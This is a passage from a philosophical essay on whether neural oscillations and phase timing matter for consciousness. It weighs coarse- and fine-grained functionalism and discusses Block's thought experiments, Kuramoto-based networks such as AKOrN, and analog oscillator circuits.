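Two other replies concede less. The first is that experience might come in degrees, so that each delay removes a little of it. Whether consciousness can have borderline cases is an open question, and *AI and Consciousness* lists sharp boundaries among the features that are only possibly essential to it. The second is that small delays could add up to a large effect in a brain. If 1,200 receivers have windows spread evenly between 0 and 12 ms, each added millisecond of delay silences about 100 of them, and after 12 ms they are all silent.

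The same puzzle arises for coarse roles. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, the workspace has to broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules. If we disconnect the modules one at a time, experience has to end at some point, but no single module seems important enough to end it. We don't conclude from this that broadcasting is irrelevant to experience, and the same argument is no better when applied to millisecond changes in timing.

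### Rhythms as one means among others

The most serious argument for coarse-grained functionalism is that rhythms are only how brains happen to carry out a role. In Fries's proposal, a receiving area picks up signals from one source, P, and ignores those from another, Q, because P's signals arrive when the area's cells are excitable. A switch that connected P and disconnected Q would make the same selection without any part having to oscillate. Similarly, if synchrony binds red to square, a machine could bind them by storing both in the same record.

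One reply is that the switch duplicates only part of what the rhythm does. A shift in a receiving area's cycle changes how readily the area responds to every signal that reaches it, including those from areas other than P and Q. Other influences can shift the cycle too. A switch that duplicated all of this would need many settings, each sensitive to the others, and would start to resemble the rhythm it replaced. This is a reason to doubt that the switch and the rhythm are equivalent at a fine grain, but the coarse-grained functionalist agrees that they aren't and thinks the difference doesn't matter.

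The disagreement is about why selection should be the role that counts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count a feature only if it helps explain what consciousness is useful for. If Godfrey-Smith is right that experience has no biological function of its own, this test can find the basis of selection and planning but may miss the basis of experience. Their thought experiments have a similar limitation. The person we imagine with a much larger memory still talks and acts as we do, so we naturally assume they are conscious. We would probably assume the same about a person without synchrony.

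Neither side can settle by argument alone whether coarse roles are enough. Even an experiment that disrupted synchrony in a person's brain while preserving binding wouldn't be conclusive, because the person's reports might depend only on the coarse role and so fail to reveal a change in experience.

### Lookup tables and the nation of China

Coarse theories are more open to the charge of liberalism, which is that they attribute minds to things that lack them. Block devised the lookup-table machine to show that a system can respond intelligently without having any intelligence, and according to Pelczar he credited it with only the intelligence of a toaster. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson think the machine's flaw is that it is static. Someone wrote all its responses in advance, and the only thing that changes is which sheet it is using. A person's earlier thoughts, by contrast, help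 produce later ones.

Pelczar answers that Blockhead's later responses do depend on its earlier states, because those determine which sheet is open. He then imagines a demon who, before you were born, wrote down every state your brain could be in, and who now moves your brain from each state to the next by consulting the notes. Pelczar thinks you would still have a mind. But in his story the brain still goes through all its usual states, with its usual neurons firing, and Blockhead has nothing corresponding to them. The example shows at most that a system can have a mind even if its responses were written down in advance, and a functionalist who cares about inner roles can accept that.

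Blockhead is a problem only for input-output functionalism, but Block's other famous example applies more widely. Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* quotes the passage, in which Block imagines giving each of a billion people in China a two-way radio that connects them to one another and to an artificial body. Satellites display letters that everyone can see, showing which state the system is in. For an hour or so, the system could be functionally equivalent to you, but Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt about whether it feels anything.

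Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that the nation is far too small. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that they calculated an adequate model of the mind would need at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> people. That is roughly the number of joint states of 100 million parts that can each be on or off. The figure makes sense if people stand for states of the whole system. If they stand for neurons, a billion people would need to simulate only about 100 neurons each. So how unrealistic the nation is depends on how finely it copies the brain.

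*Four Challenges to Functionalism* concedes that the population is too small, the process would be too slow and people would get bored, but insists that the case is still intelligible. It concludes that if the nation would have no mental states like ours, "functionalism of just about any variety must be false". Campero and colleagues raise the narrower possibility that the example shows only that consciousness places limits on the spacing and timing of a computation, in which case a fine-grained functionalist could welcome it.

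Timing requirements do little to exclude the nation from having a mind. Suppose a person takes a second to pass on a message that a neuron passes on in 5 ms. The nation then runs 200 times slower than a brain, so a 40 Hz cycle lasts 5 seconds and a lag of 36 degrees lasts half a second. People with radios and watches could keep to that schedule, so the nation would have the right phase relations, yet if it seemed mindless before, it still does. Requiring absolute timing would exclude it, but only until someone replaced the people with something faster. Godfrey-Smith can add that the nation lacks anything physically like a brain's dynamics, which may be true, but then the similarity he requires goes well beyond phase relations.

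Coarse-grained functionalism also has a problem with very small systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a system of five neurons. Two act as perceptual modules, two as a workspace and one as an action module that moves a robot's limb. With a few more neurons, the system might satisfy all their conditions for consciousness, but they find it implausible that so few neurons could be conscious. They suggest that there may be a further condition, such as the capacity to think or to act as an agent, which tiny networks lack and language agents could have. They also say that they know of no condition in the spirit of their approach that would exclude language agents. Requiring large-scale rhythms would exclude them, but their approach treats rhythms as mere implementation. Timing alone wouldn't exclude the tiny network, because two neurons can be phase-locked, so the requirement would have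 to specify that the rhythms be large-scale.

### Oscillations as a coarse pattern

A brain rhythm is itself coarse, although the dispute so far has set coarse roles against fine timing. Describing a rhythm leaves out most of what billions of individual cells are doing. In *Consciousness Is Not Computation*, Ruffini uses this to argue that someone who thinks the mind is computational can accept that oscillations matter. He is answering Godfrey-Smith's article *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, published by the Institute of Art and Ideas.

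Ruffini thinks the debate turns on a narrow idea of computation as shuffling symbols. On his definition, a system A computes a system B if there are simplified descriptions of both whose dynamics are mathematically identical:

$$C(A) \cong C(B)$$

A computer that models the ocean computes it in this sense, because a simplified description of the computer's registers changes in the same way as a simplified description of the water. The relation is symmetrical, so the ocean also computes the computer.

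Neural oscillations then count as computation. Individual spikes are all-or-nothing events, and the smooth wave is a simplified description of a great many of them. Ruffini suggests that the level of waves may be the best one at which to study what the brain computes, because it compresses an unmanageable number of events into a few informative patterns. In a model he and his colleagues built of how the brain might compare its predictions with sensory data, a slow rhythm encodes the prediction. A fast rhythm carries the sensory data in its envelope, the rise and fall in the height of its waves. The interaction between the two rhythms gives the prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and the data.

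This definition lets us say both that the brain computes and that its rhythms matter. But Godfrey-Smith's objection was that copying a brain's abstract organization in silicon would leave out physical differences that matter to experience, and calling those differences computational doesn't remove them. The definition also allows descriptions so crude that each system has just one state, in which case all the descriptions match and every system counts as computing every other. To draw a conclusion about consciousness from the definition, one has to say which simplified description matters.

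Ruffini proposes that a system we could meaningfully associate with experience runs a compressed model of its world, evaluates some states as better than others, and chooses actions by working out what would happen if it acted differently. He allows that a system's material affects which computations are possible and how fast they run. But these three conditions are broad roles, and a system without oscillations might fill them. He can therefore treat oscillations as central to how brains work without requiring them in other systems.

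## Whether phase-tagged networks qualify

Phase-tagged networks are a useful test case because they use phases even though nothing in the machine needs to oscillate. For each view of functional organization, we can ask whether these networks share the part of the brain's organization that involves phase. Whether binding features is enough for consciousness is a separate question.

### Adding activations that have a phase

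The activation of a unit in an ordinary artificial network is a single number, its strength. In a complex-valued network it is a complex number, which we can picture as an arrow whose length is the strength and whose direction is the phase. To add two activations, we put the tail of the second arrow at the tip of the first and draw a new arrow from start to finish. Two inputs of strength 1 add up to 2 if they are in phase, because both arrows point the same way. They add up to 0 if they are 180 degrees apart, because the second arrow leads back to the start. For any phase difference δ up to 180 degrees, the strength of the sum is

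$$|1 + e^{i\delta}| = 2\cos(\delta/2)$$

A unit can thus respond to the phase relation between its inputs just by adding them. Let A and B, the two populations that fire at 40 Hz, be inputs of strength 1. In the original circuit, B is 36 degrees behind A and the sum is 1.90. In the delayed circuit, B is 144 degrees behind and the sum is 0.62. A unit with a threshold of about 1.62 is active for phase differences of up to 72 degrees, the same range as the receiver with the 5 ms window. It responds correctly in both circuits, although the program does not represent volleys or time in milliseconds.

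The match holds only while the strengths stay the same. If A and B each had a strength of 3, the sum in the delayed circuit would be 1.85 and the unit would become active, whereas the receiver does not respond to volleys that arrive too far apart, however strong they are. A designer could remove this difference by dividing the sum by the total strength of the inputs.

Binding works the same way. In the earlier example, "red" and "square" have a phase of 40 degrees, and "green" and "round" have a phase of 200. A unit that adds "red" and "square" gets 2, while one that adds "red" and "round" gets 0.35.

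A pair of ordinary numbers can replace each complex number. For example, an arrow of length 1 at 40 degrees reaches 0.77 to the right and 0.64 upwards. A complex-valued network is therefore equivalent to an ordinary network with twice as many units and certain restrictions on its connections. This doesn't show that the phases exist only in our description, because the restrictions have a real effect in a network that uses phases purely as tags. If we turn every arrow by the same angle, all the groupings stay the same, because only the differences between phases matter. Similarly, the receiver keeps firing if A's and B's signals both take an extra 7.5 ms to arrive.

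Networks like this have existed for decades. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) recount in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* that researchers were using synchronization to bind features in artificial networks by 1991, and that Reichert and Serre in 2013 and Löwe and others in 2022 used complex-valued units to do this. In 2023, Löwe and others extended the arrows from two dimensions to many. These networks did well on fairly artificial images, such as simple shapes, but struggled with photographs.

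### Oscillators that pull on each other

In the Kuramoto model, named after the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, phases change over time. Each oscillator has a phase θ and a natural frequency ω, which is the speed at which its phase would advance if nothing affected it. The other oscillators pull on it:

$$\dot{\theta}_i = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

The left side is the rate at which oscillator *i*'s phase changes, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ is how strongly oscillator *j* affects it. A positive coupling draws the two phases together and a negative one pushes them apart. The effect is strongest when the phases are 90 degrees apart and vanishes when they are equal.

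A computer applies this rule in small steps. Suppose two oscillators have equal frequencies, a coupling of 1 in each direction and a gap of 90 degrees, and the step size is 0.1. In the first step, each oscillator moves 0.1 × sin 90° = 0.1 radians, or about 5.7 degrees, towards the other. The gap shrinks to about 78.5 degrees after this step, about 67 degrees after the second and about 13 degrees after the tenth.

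These figures don't depend on how long the computer takes to run a step. The gap reaches 78.5 degrees after one step, whether that step takes a microsecond or a year. The step size is an amount of time in the model and has no fixed relation to real time.

Oscillators with different frequencies can also lock. Suppose one of the two gains 1 radian on the other per unit of model time when they are uncoupled. With the couplings still at 1, the pull between them cancels this gain when 2 sin δ = 1, so the gap between their phases settles at 30 degrees. If the gain were more than 2 radians, the pull could never cancel it, since a sine is never more than 1, and the phases would keep drifting. The model therefore has phase-locking with a stable lag, and conditions under which locking fails. But the lag is a relation between stored numbers and need not correspond to any delay between events in the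 computer.

### Networks built on the Kuramoto rule

Miyato and colleagues built networks of such oscillators, called AKOrN after the title of their paper. Each unit is an arrow of length 1, usually in four dimensions. At every step, three things can turn it: its own natural rotation, a bias that depends on the input, and the pull of the other units, through couplings learned in training. The network then resets the arrow's length to 1. After a fixed number of steps (8 for most of the image tasks), a readout stage adds up many weighted arrows and takes the length of the sum. As in the two-arrow example, this length depends on how the arrows point relative to each other, so it stays the same if they all turn together.

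These units differ from the textbook phase-tagged unit in two ways. First, their arrows all have the same length, so a unit has no strength of its own and can't indicate that a feature is absent. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge that this makes AKOrN unsuitable for tasks that require remembering whether something occurred, and that real neurons differ because they can be silent. Second, a single angle can't specify a direction in four dimensions. In two dimensions it could, and the rule would reduce to Kuramoto's when the couplings are plain numbers and there is no input. But the two-dimensional version failed at the tasks closest to binding and reasoning. It solved almost no Sudoku puzzles, even of the kind it had trained on, while the four-dimensional version solved all of those. The two-dimensional version did much better than the four-dimensional one at recognizing photographs altered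 to mislead it.

The researchers tested binding by checking whether the network's internal groupings matched the objects in an image. On a standard set of computer-generated scenes, AKOrN scored 88.5 out of 100, while the best competing method scored 92.9. On a version with unfamiliar shapes and materials, AKOrN scored 87.7, slightly ahead of all the competitors. On a version in which objects blended into the background, it scored 77.0, well behind the best competitor's 86.2.

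The researchers trained the networks on Sudoku boards with 31 to 42 given digits and also tested them on harder boards with as few as 17. AKOrN solved 52% of the harder boards when it ran for extra steps. A similar network that repeated its calculations without the Kuramoto rule solved 34%. AKOrN's best result, 89.5%, also required running it from up to 4,096 random starting points and keeping the answer with the lowest "energy", which is lower when the oscillators better satisfy their couplings.

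To check that the Kuramoto rule mattered, the team replaced it with the standard way of updating a network's state. The score for grouping objects fell from 80.5 to 66.2 in a smaller version of the network. Average accuracy on the easier Sudoku boards fell from 100% to about 60% and varied greatly between training runs. The Kuramoto dynamics evidently affect what this network does, so they belong to its functional organization, whether or not it resembles a brain.

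Several groups have since adapted the idea. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) applies it to language models. Each token, a word or piece of a word, has a set of true phases instead of four-dimensional directions. The coupling comes from attention, the operation that determines how much each token draws on the others. The paper compares this design with matched transformers, the standard type of language model, on encyclopedia text and code. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses an AKOrN encoder to make image recognition more resistant to tampering.

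Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, compared a modified AKOrN with two networks that have no oscillators, ItrSA++ and TRM. All three repeat the same calculation many times to solve very hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes. The researchers added feedback that pushes apart the internal states of squares to which the network currently gives different answers. With it, the networks solved these percentages of the problems:

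| Network | Oscillators | Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN | Yes | 91.5 | 78.8 |
| ItrSA++ | No | 77.0 | 85.3 |
| TRM | No | 74.2 | 92.8 |

The comparison is rough, because the results for AKOrN and ItrSA++ are the best of four attempts and TRM had only one. But it doesn't suggest that oscillators help with reasoning in general, since AKOrN, the only one of the three with oscillators, came first on one task and last on the other.

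### Binding with and without phases

All the competitors in that test of computer-generated scenes used slots. Each slot stores the description of one object, and the slots compete to account for the parts of an image. A network that puts "red" and "square" in the same slot has bound them without using phase. On the coarse-grained view, a slot-based network and AKOrN both fill the binding role to the extent that they group features correctly, and AKOrN's use of phase makes no further difference. If phases turned out to bind features better than slots do, engineers would have a reason to use them, but a coarse-grained functionalist could still hold that both networks fill the same role, one better than the other.

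Even networks without oscillators group things much as AKOrN does. Kamiya and colleagues found that when AKOrN solves a Sudoku puzzle, the arrows for squares with the same digit point the same way and those for different digits point in different directions. They saw similar clusters in the networks without oscillators. In AKOrN, nearly all the arrows for blank squares were aligned while the puzzle was unsolved, but only some agreed once it was solved, so more alignment didn't mean better grouping.

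Phase tagging matters most on the view that relative timing counts, but only in the abstract. On this view, a mind needs parts that respond to phase differences in the right way, regardless of what carries the phases. A slot-based network does not meet this requirement, because nothing in it corresponds to a lag that could be larger or smaller. A phase-tagged network can meet it. If the phase of "red" shifts by 10 degrees, "red" and "square" still add up to 1.99, but if it shifts by 90 degrees, they add up to only 1.41. The effect grows smoothly with the difference, as it would for a population of receivers with windows of various lengths.

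But some of these networks may not have phases in the relevant sense, because phase requires a cycle and they have none. Kamiya and colleagues dropped the natural frequencies from their main version of AKOrN for simplicity. Its arrows still turn towards and away from each other, but no arrow has a rotation of its own. Once they settle, "in phase" means only that two arrows point the same way. With natural frequencies, two units that are in phase reach the same point in a cycle at the same step. That is a relation between events, though we can time the events only by counting the model's steps. So a functionalist who cares about relative timing has a reason to think the version with frequencies qualifies, and much less reason to think the other does.

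Miyato and colleagues also keep each input constant while the oscillators run, so it can't matter when in the cycle an input arrives, the way it did for Bishop's rabbit. They note that inputs could vary over time. A network with natural frequencies and intermittent inputs would share more of the brain's organization than AKOrN does, and would need no new hardware.

### A modelled rhythm and a rhythm of the machine

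Godfrey-Smith accepts that a computer can represent oscillations, but he denies that this gives the machine rhythms of its own. Suppose a processor updates 1,000 simulated oscillators one at a time, taking a microsecond for each. The first and last oscillators have the same phase, but the processor writes their values 999 microseconds apart, while it writes the values of the first and second, which have opposite phases, only 1 microsecond apart. A chip that updated all 1,000 together would write their values at the same moment, whatever their phases. Neither machine's timing matches the timing in the model.

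A stored phase may still go through a cycle. With a suitable natural frequency, it might run through 0, 36, 72 degrees and so on, returning to 0 after ten steps, and one could call this a rhythm in the memory. But as Shiller points out, programs don't necessarily keep a value in the same place, so an oscillator's number may occupy one set of memory cells at one step and another set later. There may then be no single physical thing that goes through the cycle, so Godfrey-Smith seems to be right about the machine.

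The best reply on behalf of the network is that its phase values affect what it computes. If we change the phase of "red" from 40 degrees to 200, the network binds red to round instead of square, and whatever depends on that binding changes too. Campero and colleagues contrast a computer that runs an algorithm with a description of the algorithm on a wall. Painting over one of the phases on the wall would change no other number, whereas changing a phase in the network does change others. The phases therefore pass the same test that the lag between A and B must pass to be part of a circuit's functional organization.

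Godfrey-Smith already accepts a similar point about spikes, saying that a computer can give cell-to-cell signalling a "kind of physical reality" in its hardware as well as represent it. But in an artificial network a unit's strength, like its phase, is a stored number that affects other stored numbers when the processor uses it. If this is enough for real signalling, phases that affect each other in the same way ought to be enough for real phase-dependent interactions.

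He could answer that signalling is one thing affecting another, while a rhythm is something rising and falling over time, and that a computer can have signalling without rhythm. This answer explains why he treats the two differently, but it also shows that a phase-tagged network lacks less than he suggests, because its interactions depend on phase and only the rhythm is missing. He argues that rhythms matter partly because they organize the interactions between cells. If that were all they did, the network would have what matters. His case against it has to rest on the other things rhythms do in a brain, such as changing how a cell responds to every signal that reaches it, and letting mood, tiredness and the senses all shape one state.

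Shiller questions whether stored values do any causal work. Neurons stimulate each other directly, but the data in a computer's memory do nothing until the processor loads, alters and stores them. He suggests that a system may have the right functional organization only if its parts actively produce their own changes of state. He is ambivalent about most requirements of this kind, but he thinks his example of a machine that builds a series of frozen brains gives this one some support. If the requirement is right, it excludes stored strengths as well as stored phases. It would also count against ordinary computers in general and undermine Godfrey-Smith's concession about signalling.

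### Oscillators made of circuits

Some machines compute with the phases of physical oscillations. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) surveys devices of this kind built from electrical circuits, lasers, magnets and tiny vibrating structures. An early example is the physicist William Thomson's tide-predicting machine, in which rotating parts represented the phases of the lunar and solar tides. To make predictions, the machine had to run faster than the sea, so its physical cycles matched the tides' relative timing but not their absolute timing.

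In *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network*, Carvalho, Ulmann and colleagues (2025) built a small network of this kind and a digital version of it. The network recognizes handwritten digits from a stream of 784 pixels. Each of its four units behaves like a weight on a spring that gradually comes to rest unless the pixels or the other units push it. The researchers trained the digital version, then transferred the learned settings to an analog computer, where the state of each unit is a voltage that rises and falls.

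The digital version measures time in pixels. A unit might complete one cycle every 28 pixels, which is one row of the picture, but this doesn't determine its cycles per second. The researchers can also change the step size without affecting the network's behaviour, as long as they rescale the frequencies, damping and couplings to match. For the analog version, they had to choose a duration in seconds. With their settings, the fastest possible oscillation was 16 Hz, so 28 cycles would take at least 1.75 seconds. They chose 6 seconds, which makes 28 cycles about 4.7 Hz. The network therefore has a speed in seconds only when it is built in hardware, and the engineer largely chooses that speed.

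The voltages followed the digital version's dynamics closely in most tests. But when the researchers fed them into the digital version's readout, the stage that turns the state of the four units into an answer, the answers matched the digital version's only 28.39% of the time. The readout relied on differences between numbers that were too fine for the circuit to reproduce. Once the researchers trained a new readout on the voltages, the circuit recognized digits about as well as the digital version.

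The two versions illustrate the problem of grain, since they have the same oscillations at a coarse grain but not at a fine one. Which grain matters depends on what responds to the oscillations, and the two readouts responded to different details. Having real rhythms doesn't make the analog circuit a closer copy of the digital network, or make the digital network a failed copy of the circuit. The analog circuit also shows that a system can both model a rhythm and have one, since it models the equations of four oscillators with four voltages that oscillate. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a machine can model a rhythm by producing one, because a rhythm is a pattern in time and doesn't require a particular material.

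Godfrey-Smith might not accept such a circuit. He has in mind hardware in which the sizes and shapes of the parts affect how the rhythms keep going, whereas in Carvalho's circuit this depends mostly on programmable settings. More importantly, the oscillations are the only activity in the network Carvalho and colleagues built, so they have no separate signalling to organize. The network also has only four units, too few for anything like a large-scale rhythm. None of this rules out a larger circuit in which rhythms and signals interact, and Campero and colleagues note that an argument against consciousness in digital machines needn't apply to hardware modelled on the brain.

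Physical rhythms are also easy to find in machines very unlike brains. The MUSASINO-1, a Japanese computer of 1957, represented bits as phases of electrical oscillations. If someone ran a slot-based network on it, the hardware would use phases throughout, but the network itself would have none. In an ordinary processor, millions of components respond to a clock signal that keeps them in step, but the clock ticks the same way whether the program is binding red to square or adding up a bill. So a requirement for physical rhythms must also specify that the rhythm varies with what the system is processing and that its phase affects that processing.

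### Verdicts on three kinds of network

In the table, "yes" means that, for binding, the system shares the organization that a view treats as relevant. The last column describes a larger circuit like Carvalho's that could bind features, which the existing circuit doesn't do.

| What counts | Slot-based network | Phase-tagged network on an ordinary computer | Analog oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
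| Only the mapping from inputs to outputs | Yes, if the outputs match | Yes, if the outputs match | Yes, if the outputs match |
| Broad roles, such as binding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative timing in the abstract | No | Yes, most clearly if its units have frequencies | Yes |
| Relative timing of physical events | No | No, as normally run | Yes |
| Absolute timing | No | No, as normally run | Yes, at the right speed |
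| Large-scale physical rhythms that interact with signalling | No | No | Only if the circuit also has separate signals |

The phrase "as normally run" matters because a programmer could pace the computer. Suppose the processor takes a millisecond to update 1,000 oscillators, waits for a clock before starting each step, and advances each phase by 14.4 degrees per step. A full cycle then takes 25 steps, or 25 ms, so the simulated oscillators run at 40 Hz, and any two that are in phase reach 0 degrees within the same millisecond. The network now has the right relative and absolute timing, to the nearest millisecond, because of the same sort of scheduling that drew Pac-Man's dots on the Atari.

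Pacing doesn't satisfy the last row of the table, because the cycling values are still numbers that a processor reads and rewrites. But pacing makes it harder to say what the machine lacks. Suppose engineers connect the paced computer to living cells, so that it sends a volley whenever the stored phase of A or B passes 0 degrees. If B's phase is 36 degrees behind A's, its volleys come 2.5 ms later, give or take a millisecond, and the receiver fires as it did before. If someone changes the stored difference to 144 degrees, the receiver stops firing. Anything that responds only to the timing of A's and B's volleys would respond to the computer in the same way. Cells that also responded to the weak currents around real populations would not, unless engineers reproduced those currents too.
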